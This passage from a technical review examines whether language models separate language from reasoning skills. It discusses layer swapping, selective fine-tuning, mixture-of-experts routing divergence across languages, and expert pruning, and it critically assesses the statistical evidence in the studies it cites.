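Compared with the mathematics copy alone, the default swap helped in Swahili and Telugu and hurt in Bengali and Japanese, so the mean scores are the same. The best settings add one point, but that column reports the highest scores from a range of settings, which gives it an advantage. Most of the improvement over the original model came from training on English mathematics, with no training in the target language. This suggests that the languages already share much of what the model uses for mathematics, and that a swap is mainly useful where the model is weak in the language.

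The English scores are better evidence that the two skills can be separated. The original model scored 56.0 percent in English, and the mathematics copies scored 66.2. Replacing their outer layers with those from a Swahili copy gave an average of 64.7, which kept 85 percent of the gain even though the new layers had never been trained on mathematics. However, the fine-tuning was short and changed the weights little. Bandarkar and colleagues think this is probably why averaging the layers at the boundaries made no measurable difference.

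For Swahili, they also trained a single model on both datasets together. It averaged 32.1 percent, against 32.4 for the default swap. They emphasise the best scores, which were 37.2 percent for a swapped model and 32.8 for a jointly trained one, but these were the best of nine swapped pairs and the best of three jointly trained checkpoints. On a test of 250 questions, a score near 32 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best of nine would probably beat the best of three even if the methods were equally good.

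Merging can also work without assigning layers to skills. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, combined copies trained in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu with one trained on English safety examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, layer swapping averaged 49.6 percent on MGSM, while *task arithmetic*, which adds up the two copies' weight changes throughout the network, averaged 50.0. Swapping was somewhat safer, with 31.5 percent unsafe answers against 34.9. But the English safety copy alone gave only 24.2 percent unsafe answers, so safety training also transferred across languages without merging. In general, safety training changed the middle layers more and language training changed the outer ones more, but this pattern was less clear in Bengali and Swahili.

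*Model Merging* (2026) reports larger gains. It merged a mathematics model with versions of Mistral 7B tuned to different languages, using an evolutionary search to choose the proportions. The result beat both originals by 10 to 20 percent on translated word problems. Answers counted as correct only if they were in the target language, so part of the gain may come from answering in the right language.

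### Training each part on its own data

If language and mathematics use different weights, training each set of weights only on its own data should help. Bandarkar and Peng (2025) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, using the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Aya Expanse and Falcon 3. They assigned the outer layers to the target language and the middle layers to English mathematics. The table shows average MGSM scores in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

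| Training | Weights trained | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 19.0 |
| English mathematics only | All | 19.6 |
| Target language only | All | 20.3 |
| Both datasets mixed | All | 20.4 |
| Both datasets in alternating steps | Each dataset updates only its assigned weights | 21.0 |
| Separate copies, then layer swapping | Only the assigned weights in each copy | 20.4 |
| Separate copies, then layer swapping | All | 21.5 |

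Layer swapping beat training on mixed data by 1.1 points, which is equivalent to fewer than 3 of MGSM's 250 questions. The methods ranked similarly with LoRA, which uses less compute and trains small added matrices instead of the weights themselves, and the differences between the methods were significant overall in a rank-based test. But Bandarkar and Peng tried three slightly different divisions of the weights and generally reported the best one for each setting, an advantage that training on mixed data could not have.

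The alternating method was the most direct attempt to train the two skills in different weights at once. It did better than training on mixed data, but not better than swapping layers between fully trained copies. Dividing the weights during training therefore seems to help a little, but the best results came from training all the weights of a separate copy on each dataset and then combining layers from the copies.

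### Do the two sets of weights overlap?

Bandarkar and Peng describe the parameters that matter most for mathematics and for multilingual ability as "distinctly non-overlapping". To check their divisions, they trained the four models on English mathematics while freezing some of the weights, so that training could not change them, and then tested the models in English. For comparison, they also trained all the weights and then reset the ones frozen in the first experiment to their original values.

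| Weights kept at their original values | Frozen during training (%) | Reset after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All (no training) | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Middle layers (the "wrong" choice) | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| First 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| First 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| All attention weights, plus feed-forward weights in the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| None | 80.1 | 80.1 |

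The models scored 78.4 percent before any training. Training only the middle layers, the favoured division, raised the score to 79.8 percent, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 1.7 from full training. Training only the outer layers gave 78.2 percent, no improvement, so the choice of layers mattered even though the two final scores are close.

These differences are very small. The 1.6-point gap between the two choices is about four questions per model. If two versions of a model disagree on 8 percent of the questions, the standard error of the gap over four models and 250 questions is √(0.08/1000), or about 0.9 points, so the gap is less than two standard errors. The paper also reports two different averages, 80.1 and 81.3 percent, for what appears to be the same kind of full training on mathematics, a difference of 1.2 points.

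The result is more believable because it agrees with the earlier layer-swapping study, in which mathematics training added ten points in English and most of that gain remained after the outer layers were replaced. Bandarkar and Peng started with models that had less room to improve, because developers had already tuned them heavily, including on mathematics.

Even a large gap would not show that the two skills use separate weights. Frozen layers still process every question, so freezing shows where training can add to a skill but not which weights the skill uses. The researchers also chose sets that don't overlap, and the results don't determine how the weights should be divided. One of the three divisions assigns the attention weights in the middle layers to language and the other two assign them to mathematics, yet all three give nearly the same score. In MoE models, researchers can instead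 compare which experts each skill uses.

A stronger test would train the outer and middle layers separately on each dataset and measure both skills each time. If the weights are separate, training the middle layers on Bengali should not improve the model's Bengali. Bandarkar and Peng report that training only the weights assigned to language improved language skill about as much as full training did. This shows that training those weights is enough to improve the skill, but training only the middle layers might also have been enough.

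### Why resetting beat freezing

Resetting did at least as well as freezing for every division in the table, although its advantage was at most 0.7 points and disappeared for the favoured division. The difference was larger in the merged models, where swapping fully trained copies gave 21.5 percent and swapping partly frozen ones gave 20.4 percent. These results seem surprising, because freezing lets the trainable weights adapt to the final form of the rest, while resetting removes changes that the remaining weights may have come to depend on.

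Bandarkar and Peng suggest that changing the extra weights during training helps the model reach a good solution, even if researchers later discard those changes. They compare this to pruning, which works better after training than before it. A simpler explanation is that the partly frozen models had not finished learning. They improved more slowly, and all the models trained for only one pass through the data. Training the partly frozen models for longer would test this.

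When every layer is trainable, the outer layers may also learn some features of the training examples, such as their wording, that are of little use in the test. Resetting the outer layers then removes what they learned. If the outer layers are frozen instead, the middle layers have to learn those features as well.

It may also seem surprising that layers from two separately trained copies work together at all. Bandarkar and Peng attribute this to the roughly linear effect of small weight changes. If Δ_math is the change to the middle layers and Δ_lang the change to the outer ones, a model's output f is approximately

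f(θ + Δ_math + Δ_lang) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f · Δ_math + ∇f · Δ_lang

The two effects add up, but they would also add up if mathematics and language shared many weights, as long as both changes were small. A successful merge is therefore weak evidence of separation. The stronger evidence is that mathematics training keeps its effect when researchers undo its changes to the outer layers.

### Do different languages change the same weights?

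Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, compared weight changes between languages more directly. They trained six copies of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B to write long chains of reasoning, one copy each in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. The examples came from one English collection, which they machine-translated, and each copy trained on about 10 billion tokens.

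For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the weight changes in every pair of copies. The similarity averaged about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22, counting from zero, and was much lower at both ends of the network. Unrelated changes to millions of weights would have a similarity close to zero, so training on the six languages changed the middle layers in much the same way.

Lasbordes and colleagues add that a single direction accounts for 65 to 74 percent of the variation among the six changes in these layers. This is largely the same finding, because for six changes of equal size with pairwise similarities of 0.6, the share must be (1 + 5 × 0.6)/6, or 67 percent.

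The low similarity in the outer layers supports the claim that the changes to these layers were language-specific, but not the stronger claim that each language has its own weights there. The same matrices changed in all six copies, but in different directions, and the changes were about as large in the outer layers as in the middle ones.

The researchers then replaced layers 13 to 22 of the French copy with those of the English copy. The French copy's average over five sets of tests rose from 72.4 to 74.7 percent, and it still reasoned in French. The same swap raised scores in German, Spanish and Swahili by 2.1 to 2.6 points. In Chinese, it made about 60 percent of the reasoning chains slip into English, so the researchers ended the swap at layer 20 and gained only 0.8 points. The depth at which layers begin to control the output language seems to vary by language.

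Middle layers from the German or Chinese copy did not improve the French copy and hardly harmed it, with averages of 72.1 and 72.3 percent. Middle layers trained in different languages therefore seem compatible, and the English ones are better. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that reasoning training works best in English because the middle layers already favour English. But the English copy was also the only one trained on original text rather than machine translations. Training an English copy on text translated into French and back would show how much data quality contributes to its advantage.

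### Training only the outer layers

If the outer layers handle language, training them alone should change how a model uses a language without changing its other skills. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-32B, which often answers in the wrong language. They trained only its last two layers, using multiple-choice business questions with reasoning in the language of the question. They then tested it on other subjects, with instructions in English and questions in various languages. The share of answers in the intended language rose from 8 to 99.6 percent, almost the same as with full training.

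This is strong evidence that a small part of the network is enough to control the output language. However, the model's MGSM score also rose, from 66.6 to 86.8 percent, compared with 90.5 percent after full training. Training two layers on business questions is unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic. More likely, the model could already solve the problems, and the training made it write out its reasoning or give its answers in the expected form. A higher score on a task therefore doesn't show that the trained weights perform it. The same concern applies to the much smaller gains from mathematics training above.

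As a control, Tamo and colleagues trained randomly chosen layers instead, and the MGSM score fell to 0.1 percent. The drop probably came from unstable training, since full training also changed those layers and improved the model. The result is therefore weak evidence about where language control is located.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAX2*, used the same idea to improve translation. They trained the first 4 and last 15 layers of Qwen3-8B on translated sentence pairs and froze the 17 layers in between. Translation from English into Swahili improved from 6.5 to 26.5 on a version of BLEU, and the model did about as well as before on 15 reasoning tests. Full fine-tuning on the same data made translation worse in most languages.

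That fits a separation between language and reasoning, but Gao and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained on computer code. With one of two code datasets, their method raised all four programming scores by 0.7 to 2.3 points, while full fine-tuning lowered three of them. With the other dataset, both methods lowered every score, but theirs lowered them slightly less. Some of the benefit of freezing the middle layers therefore seems to come from changing fewer weights in an already well-trained model, whether the new material is Swahili or code.

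## How do mixture-of-experts models route text in different languages?

In *ST-MoE*, Zoph, Bello and colleagues at Google (2022) trained an MoE model on several languages and examined which tokens went to each expert in its encoder, the half of the model that reads the input. They found experts that specialised in types of token, but none that specialised in a particular language. One expert mostly received numbers, another proper names, and a third prepositions and conjunctions, including both English "for" and French "pour". Tokens from English, French, Japanese and Chinese went to the same experts.

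Unlike studies of older models, studies of newer ones find that languages use different experts in the last layers and usually also in the first, but more similar experts in the middle. The results probably differ because developers balanced the load on the experts differently and researchers examined different parts of the network.

Zoph and colleagues suggest that their result arose because they applied the penalty for uneven expert use within groups of 2 to 4 passages. A group that small contains only a few languages, so the penalty pushes the router to spread each language over many experts. The researchers also tried balancing over all groups together, but this usually made the load less even and the model worse.

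Qiu and colleagues later got better models by balancing over a large batch. In their tests, many of the same experts were unusually active on all three Chinese collections (instructions, law and literature), but hardly any of these experts were unusually active on computer code. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, also suggest that the usual penalty may be why earlier work found little specialisation. Some developers now do without the penalty. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 balances its experts by adjusting a bias for each one, which leaves them freer to specialise.

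The encoder may also have been the wrong place to look for language-specific routing. *Fixing MoE Over-Fitting on Low-Resource Languages in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2022) examined a translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers, which write the translation. Across 53 languages, expert use differed most between languages in the late decoder layers, where related languages used similar experts. This pattern was weaker in the early encoder layers and barely appeared in the layers in between. *No Language Left Behind* had described the same pattern a few months earlier, also for 53 languages and in nearly the same words, so the two reports probably describe one set of experiments.

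### Measuring routing divergence

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar and colleagues measured how differently a model routes a sentence and its English translation. Translations don't line up token by token, so they compared averages over whole sentences:

1. Run a FLORES sentence through the model. At each layer, record the router's weights for each token, using a softmax over all the experts and not only the chosen ones.
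2. Average these weights over the tokens. The result q has one number per expert, and the numbers add up to one.
3. Do the same for the English version.
4. Compare the two averages using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, JS = ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ rᵢ log₂(rᵢ/mᵢ), where r is the English average and m is the midpoint of q and r.
5. Correct for entropy, as explained below, and average over all sentences.

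The table shows an invented layer with four experts.

| Text | Average weights | Divergence from English (bits) | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | – | – |
| Language A | 0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Language B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

For language A, the midpoint weights are 0.375, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.125. The second and third experts add nothing to the divergence because their weights are the same in both texts. The other two add very little because their weights are close to the midpoint. Most of language B's weight goes to an expert that English rarely uses, so its divergence from English is more than 80 times as large as language A's.

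The correction is needed because routers concentrate their weights on fewer experts in later layers, which affects the raw divergence. The divergence equals the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two texts. With E experts, no distribution can have an entropy above log₂ E, so the divergence cannot exceed

F = log₂ E − (H(q) + H(r))/2

Bandarkar and colleagues divide the divergence by F, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

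When both texts spread their weights almost evenly, F is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small differences, as for language A. When routing is concentrated, F can be much larger than the maximum possible divergence between two distributions, which is 1 bit. Suppose two languages have no experts in common and each divides its weight evenly among 8 of 128 experts. Their divergence is 1 bit and F is 7 − 3 = 4, so the corrected value is only 0.25. If each used 64 experts instead, the corrected value would be 1. The correction therefore raises the early layers relative to the late ones, so high divergence in early layers needs confirmation from an uncorrected measure. High divergence in late layers is convincing because it appears despite the correction.

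### The U-shape

Bandarkar and colleagues applied this measure to 12 languages in four models. Divergence from English mostly followed a U-shaped curve, high in the first and last layers and low in the middle. They used the curves to decide which layers to treat as the middle in later experiments.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer (used per token) | Layers treated as the middle | Divergence over depth |
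| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 (8) | 8–35 | Clearest U-shape |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 24 | 32 (4) | 4–19 | U-shape, higher at the start than at the end |
| Phi-3.5-MoE (Microsoft) | 32 | 16 (2) | 8–17 | U-shape only without the first two layers |
| OLMoE (Allen Institute for AI) | 16 | 64 (8) | – | U-shape for French and Chinese, but not for most languages |

Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that most languages lack the U-shape in OLMoE because the model, trained mainly on English, handles them poorly. Results for Bambara, a language spoken mainly in Mali, support this explanation. All four models score near chance on Belebele in Bambara, and its divergence from English stays high at every depth. Low divergence in the middle layers therefore seems to occur only when the model handles the language well.

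Phi-3.5-MoE is a different kind of exception, because its first layer sends text in every language to the same few experts. The researchers suggest poor load balancing as a possible cause but have no other explanation. Divergence is very low in that layer, but this is hardly evidence of shared processing of meaning, because it would be low whatever the text was about. The routers in the middle layers, however, do distinguish mathematics and medicine from general text.

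In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B with a simpler measure. They counted how often the router chose each expert and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence without an entropy correction. Routing was most similar in the middle layers for English and Chinese, English and Arabic, and Chinese and Arabic. The curve was flatter for closely related languages, because their routing was also fairly similar in the early and late layers. The entropy correction therefore did not produce the early part of the U-shape in this model. However, the two studies used the same model and overlapping texts, so they are not fully independent.

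Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, ran about 1,300 passages from TED talks, in Hebrew and English, through Qwen3-30B-A3B before it was tuned to follow instructions. The cosine similarity between the two languages' expert use was again highest in the middle layers. They also tested Nemotron-3-Nano, an Nvidia model that combines attention and MoE layers with a third type of layer. Its similarity was also lowest near the output, but it did not show the same dip near the input.

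The U-shape is thus more consistent across models near the output than near the input. Routing near the output diverges between languages in all the models above, at least for languages they can process, while divergence near the input is missing in Nemotron and in the first two layers of Phi-3.5-MoE. The counts of language-specific neurons in dense models were likewise more consistent near the output. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, routing differs more between languages in the first layers than in the last.

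### Language families and scripts

Chen and colleagues also compared which experts 13 languages used at the final layer. Languages from the same family or with similar scripts, such as Russian and Ukrainian or Chinese and Japanese, tended to use similar experts. The researchers conclude that the router organises languages by family.

Script and vocabulary could explain much of this result. Chinese and Japanese belong to unrelated families but share thousands of characters. In the final layer, the router works on hidden states that the model then uses to predict the next token. If two languages often use the same tokens, similar routing there is expected and is weak evidence of shared grammar or ancestry.

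The middle layers provide better evidence that routing depends on more than script. Even there, Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing diverged much less between related languages, such as Bengali and Assamese, than between unrelated ones, such as Bengali and French. It also diverged much less between standard Arabic and Arabic written in Latin letters, which a shared script can't explain. This agrees with Karne's finding that Serbian sentences activate mostly the same features in Latin and Cyrillic letters.

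### How many experts does a language use?

Two languages can also differ in how many experts they use, which researchers measure with two kinds of entropy. *Router entropy* is the entropy of the router's weights for a single token, averaged over tokens. It is low when the router gives most of the weight for each token to a few experts. *Usage entropy* is the entropy of the total use of the experts over a whole text, so it is low when a few experts account for most of that use.

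Suppose a layer has four experts, and the router sends each token to just one of them, dividing a language's tokens evenly among the four. Router entropy, measured for each token, is then 0 bits, but usage entropy, measured across all the tokens, is 2 bits, the maximum for four experts. Low router entropy therefore doesn't mean that a language uses few experts.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that router entropy fell with depth in every language, but it fell faster in languages other than English and dropped sharply for them in the final layer. To test whether the router was also selecting the same experts repeatedly, they took 500 random pairs of tokens from each sentence and computed the Jaccard similarity between the two tokens' experts. If two tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B share 4 of their 8 experts, the similarity is 4/12, or 0.33. Random selection would average about 0.03.

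This similarity was generally higher in other languages than in English, and much higher in the last layers. It was highest for the languages with the least training text. The high similarity and low router entropy support the researchers' interpretation that the last layers have only a small set of experts for producing text in languages other than English.

Usage entropy gives similar results. Chen and colleagues divided ten languages into dominant ones (English and Chinese), high-resource ones (German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean and Arabic) and low-resource ones (Bengali and Swahili). Usage entropy was highest for the dominant languages and lowest for the low-resource ones. The older translation model also used more decoder experts to write English than to write other languages, and it used the fewest for low-resource languages.

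Bar Joseph and colleagues report that in most layers of Qwen3, usage entropy was between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, equivalent to using 32 to 45 of the 128 experts equally. Entropy was usually higher for English than for Hebrew. In the final layers, Hebrew dropped well below English, and the gap was larger than one standard deviation between passages.

They attribute the drop to the small amount of Hebrew in the training text. Further training on a mix of Hebrew and English reduced the drop, which supports this explanation. But they found a very similar drop for Japanese, which Chen and colleagues class as high-resource, so scarcity may not be the whole explanation. The variety of tokens could also matter. If a model's vocabulary contains far fewer tokens for Hebrew than for English, the last layers have fewer possible next tokens to distinguish and may need fewer experts.

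Load balancing could explain why English uses so many experts. Suppose English makes up 80 percent of a large training batch and Swahili 0.1 percent. With 128 experts and 8 choices per token, each expert processes 6.25 percent of all tokens if use is perfectly even. English tokens must then be spread over at least 0.8 × 8 / 0.0625, or about 102, experts. Every Swahili token could go to the same 8 experts and add only 0.1 percentage points to the load of each, which the load-balancing penalty would hardly discourage. A penalty computed over large batches therefore pushes the main training language to spread across many experts but lets rare languages use only a few.

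### Language-exclusive experts

Chen and colleagues also counted the experts that work mainly for one language. At each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they took the 15 experts that each of the ten languages used most. For each of these experts, they divided the frequency p with which one language's tokens went to it by the sum of the frequencies for all ten:

W = p(language) / Σ p(all languages)

An expert is *language-exclusive* if W is above 0.4 for at least one language, and *shared* otherwise. An expert that all ten languages use equally has a W of 0.1 for each. Three hypothetical experts illustrate what the rule allows.

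| Tokens that go to the expert | Highest W | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% of Swahili, 5% of each other language | 0.47 | Exclusive to Swahili |
| 90% of Swahili, 10% of each other language | 0.50 | Exclusive to Swahili |
| 30% of Spanish, 30% of French, 2% of each other language | 0.39 | Shared |

"Exclusive" here means that one language uses an expert unusually often, even if other languages use it too. The expert in the second row counts as exclusive to Swahili, although every other language uses it more than the 6.25 percent expected if all experts were used equally. The expert in the third row counts as shared, although two Romance languages account for almost all of its use.

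Exclusive experts were common in the early layers, rare in the middle and common again in the late layers. This matches the U-shape in routing divergence, as expected, because both measures come from the same routing choices. The model performs well in high-resource languages such as French and German, even though they had very few exclusive experts. It performs worse in Bengali and Swahili, which had many more. The paper is inconsistent about which group had the most, giving the dominant languages in the main text and the low-resource ones in an appendix.

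Chen and colleagues infer that high-resource languages do well because they use the same experts as English and Chinese, whereas low-resource languages have less access to those experts. The choice of languages may explain part of this difference. Spanish can share experts with French, German with English, and Japanese with Chinese, with which it also shares characters. This sharing pushes W below 0.4. Bengali and Swahili have no close relatives among the ten languages. Adding Assamese and another Bantu language would probably turn some of their exclusive experts into shared ones, just as many "Swedish" neurons in Llama 3.1 turned out to be Danish as well. Korean and Arabic would be a fairer comparison for Bengali and Swahili, since they have plenty of training text but no close relatives in the set.

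Low usage entropy also raises the count of exclusive experts. If a language sends most of its tokens to a few experts, it has high frequencies for those experts, which raises W. The high counts for Bengali and Swahili may therefore be another measure of the two languages' low entropy rather than a separate finding.

The rule also gives every language equal weight, although languages make up very different shares of the training text. The expert in the first row processes 40 percent of Swahili tokens and 5 percent of all others. If Swahili makes up 0.1 percent of the training text, the Swahili tokens sent to this expert are 0.04 percent of all tokens passing through its layer, and the tokens it receives from other languages are about 5 percent. If the routing was the same throughout training, less than 1 percent of the tokens this expert learned from were Swahili. The expert may be important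 for Swahili, but its weights would mostly reflect other languages. A count of exclusive experts is therefore weak evidence that a language has its own parameters.

Bar Joseph and colleagues used a different index for Hebrew and English, based on the average weight a that the router gives an expert:

LSI = (a_Hebrew − a_English) / (a_Hebrew + a_English)

The researchers call an expert language-specific if its index is above 0.1 or below −0.1, which requires only about 22 percent more weight in one language than in the other. They report 28 Hebrew, 44 English and 56 shared experts in Qwen3, compared with 18, 16 and 94 in Nemotron. These counts are hard to interpret because the researchers averaged the index across layers for experts with the same number. Expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next, so a Hebrew preference in one can cancel out an English preference in the other.

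### What averages over tokens hide

All these measures combine the tokens of a sentence or a whole text, so they don't show whether a word and its translation go to the same experts. Suppose a layer has two experts and half the tokens in every sentence are nouns. If English nouns go to expert 1 and all other English tokens go to expert 2, and the reverse holds for Bengali, the average weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in both languages. The divergence is then zero, even though no word goes to the same expert as its translation.

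Average expert use can also differ between languages when equivalent words go to the same experts. One expert in ST-MoE specialised in conjunctions and articles. Russian has no articles, so such an expert would receive a smaller share of Russian tokens than of English ones even if it treated both languages alike. Similarly, if the tokeniser splits Bengali words into many pieces, experts that handle the middles of words will receive a larger share of Bengali tokens. Some of the measured divergence may therefore come from grammar and tokenisation rather than from experts that specialise in a language.

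This problem is probably worst in the first layers. Bandarkar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that routing often depends on the token and little on its context. Bengali and English share few tokens, so a router that chooses experts by token will separate the two languages near the input even if no expert specialises in Bengali grammar. The low divergence in the middle layers is harder to explain by token identity, because different tokens are routed to similar experts there.

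Researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing only matching words, for instance the last token of a noun with the last token of its translation. Numbers and names that are written the same way in both texts would make an even cleaner test. If "2016" goes to different experts in a Swahili sentence and in its English translation, the difference must come from the context.

### Does similar routing make a model better at a language?

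The models tended to score higher on Belebele in languages that their middle layers routed more like English. In OLMoE, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95, depending on the layer. In GPT-OSS-20B it was between −0.40 and −0.60, and the other two models were in between.

With only 12 languages, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.58 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so most of the range for GPT-OSS-20B is not significant. The strong correlations for OLMoE may also be less informative than they look, because the model handles French and Chinese reasonably well and most of the other languages badly. Two separate clusters of points can produce a strong correlation even if divergence and accuracy are unrelated within each cluster.

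Low divergence and high accuracy could both result from a large amount of training text, or from similarity to English, since a model can more easily apply what it learned from English to a related language. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that relatedness explains only a small part of the pattern, because the curves look much the same when they measure divergence from Chinese or French instead of English. This is a good argument against relatedness but not against the amount of training text, since a model could route a language with plenty of text like English, Chinese and French because it has learned all of them well.

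Even if neither factor explains the correlation, the direction of causation would remain unclear. If a model correctly represents the meaning of a Bengali passage, its hidden states should resemble those for the English version, which leads the router to choose similar experts. Similar routing would then be a result of the model processing Bengali well. It could also be a cause, if the experts used for English are better at the task and Bengali text too rarely reaches them. Separating these explanations requires changing the router's choices, which both Bandarkar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues went on to do.

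Researchers could check within a single language whether routing is linked to accuracy. For example, they could test whether a model makes more mistakes on Belebele questions about the Bengali passages that it routes least like their English versions. The amount of Bengali training text and Bengali's distance from English are the same for every passage, so neither could explain such a link. Difficult passages could still cause both unusual routing and wrong answers, but researchers could control for difficulty using the model's accuracy on the English versions.

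## Are the experts for languages different from the experts for other skills?

Among a model's most specialised experts, those it uses much more for some languages than for English are different from those it uses much more for mathematics or medicine. It is less clear whether this holds for weakly specialised experts. Experiments that removed large numbers of experts suggest that translation into different languages relies mostly on the same experts, but that a language with little training text can depend on a few that matter little for other languages.

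### Comparing how often the router picks an expert

Routing divergence describes a whole layer. To find individual specialised experts, Bandarkar and colleagues recorded the share of tokens for which the router picked each expert. They averaged this share over the texts in a dataset and subtracted the average for general text:

Δ = average share in the dataset − average share in general text

The comparison used the English part of FLORES as the general text and set it against the same sentences in other languages, English word problems and English medical instructions. An expert counts as specialised if Δ reaches a threshold, usually 0.3, which means the router picks it for at least 30 more tokens in every hundred than in the general text.

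That difference is large for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the average expert processes 6.25 percent of tokens. These experts are invented to illustrate what the threshold includes and excludes.

| Expert | English general text | English mathematics | Bengali general text | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 45% | 6% | Task | Task |
| B | 5% | 4% | 50% | Multilingual | Multilingual |
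| C | 5% | 30% | 28% | None | Both |
| D | 1% | 20% | 1% | None | None |

Expert D gets no label at either threshold, although the router picks it 20 times as often for mathematics as for general text. Expert C would be evidence against a separation only at the lower threshold.

At thresholds of 0.3 and above, none of the four models had an expert that was both multilingual and specialised in mathematics or medicine. Bandarkar and colleagues call this lack of overlap "a very convincing display of language-task modularity". Multilingual experts were rarer in the middle layers and had smaller values of Δ there, while task experts were spread more evenly over the layers. Across whole layers, the routing of mathematical and medical text differed most from that of general text in the middle layers, where routing differed least between languages. The differences between subjects were smaller than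 those between languages.

### How much depends on the threshold?

A strict threshold makes overlap unlikely even if the two kinds of specialisation are unrelated. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers of 32 experts, or 768 experts. At a threshold of 0.3, Bandarkar and colleagues found 9 mathematics experts and 63 multilingual ones. If the two groups were independent, they would share 9 × 63/768, or 0.74, experts on average, and would share none about 46 percent of the time. The result for this model is very weak evidence of separation. Finding no overlap in four models, for medicine as well as mathematics, is more convincing, but how much more depends on how many experts pass the threshold in each model.

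The result also doesn't show whether language and mathematics use different experts within the same layer. The steering experiments, which push the router towards task experts, used nine mathematics experts from layers 4 to 19 of GPT-OSS-20B, selected at the same threshold. The model has only nine such experts, so all of them seem to be in those layers, where multilingual experts are rarer. The two groups may be separate simply because they are mostly in different layers.

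The paper gives no overlap counts for thresholds below 0.3, where they would be more informative. Bar Joseph and colleagues used a much looser rule, which classified 56 percent of Qwen3's experts as preferring Hebrew or English. If 56 percent of the experts in GPT-OSS-20B counted as multilingual, nine mathematics experts chosen independently of that group would all fall outside it only about 0.06 percent of the time. Zero overlap under such a rule would therefore be strong evidence of separation. Researchers could also avoid thresholds by correlating the two values of Δ over all the experts in a layer. The correlation should be negative if the two skills use separate experts, whereas unrelated preferences should give a correlation of zero or above, because both values of Δ subtract the same average for general text.

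It is also unclear what the task experts respond to. FLORES consists of plain sentences, while the mathematical and medical datasets consist of instructions and answers. Zhou and colleagues found that a task's format affects which neurons inside the experts matter most. The top neurons for two samples in the same format overlapped by 61 to 67 percent on average, compared with only 35 percent for multiple-choice and free-form answers. Some "mathematics experts" may therefore be experts for instructions, or for digits, like the ST-MoE expert that mostly received numbers. Comparing mathematical instructions with medical ones would remove most of the difference in format.

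### Pruning a translation model by language

The router's choices show which experts a model uses, but not which ones it needs. One way to find out is *pruning*, which here means removing experts permanently. Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, did this with Meta's translation model for 202 languages. Its encoder and decoder each have six MoE layers with 128 experts, which makes 1,536 experts in total. The researchers scored each expert by

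importance = f × exp(c)

where f is the fraction of tokens for which the expert is the router's first choice and c is the average weight it gets in those cases. They then kept 216 experts in the encoder and 72 in the decoder, removing about 80 percent. The table shows the results for translation among 53 languages. The measure, chrF++, compares short sequences of characters and words with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

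| Model | Average chrF++ |
| --- | --- |
| All 1,536 experts | 36.8 |
| 288 experts, chosen for each source and target language | 36.6 |
| 288 experts, the same for all languages | 35.3 |
| Smaller dense model without experts | 35.8 |

When the experts to keep were chosen separately for each language, most of the others could be removed for any one translation. A model that kept the same 288 experts for every language did worse than a dense model with 3.3 billion parameters. When only half the experts were removed, however, one set for all languages did as well as the full model.

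The researchers also compared the most important quarter of the experts for each of 12 language pairs. Two random quarters would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.14. In the decoder, the similarity was between 0.55 and 0.87 for translations into the same language and between 0.13 and 0.39 for translations into different ones. Some pairs of target languages, such as English and Korean, had hardly more experts in common than random sets would. In the encoder, the similarity was between 0.33 and 0.48 for translations from different languages.

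This is good evidence that the model's decoder has experts that matter mainly for one language or a few. It doesn't show whether those experts are separate from experts for mathematics, because the model was trained only to translate.

### Removing the experts that translation doesn't need

A general-purpose language model makes that comparison possible. Martin and colleagues reasoned that translation requires understanding a text and writing fluently, but little arithmetic or factual knowledge. If different experts handle these skills, a model should still translate well after losing many of its experts. They tested this mainly on GPT-OSS-20B:

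1. Have the model translate FLORES passages. For each expert, average the weight the router gives it over all tokens, counting zero whenever the router doesn't pick it. They call this average *routing mass*.
2. At each layer, measure the routing divergence between English and the target language, without the entropy correction.
3. Let every layer keep at least four experts, the number GPT-OSS-20B uses per token. Divide the remaining places among the layers in proportion to their divergence, up to the original 32.
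4. In each layer, remove the experts with the lowest routing mass until the layer reaches its quota.

Removing half the experts leaves 384. The minimum of four per layer accounts for 96 of these, and the other 288 average 12 per layer. A layer with average divergence keeps 16 experts, one with twice the average keeps 28, and one with half the average keeps 10. The layers that look most language-specific therefore keep the most experts.

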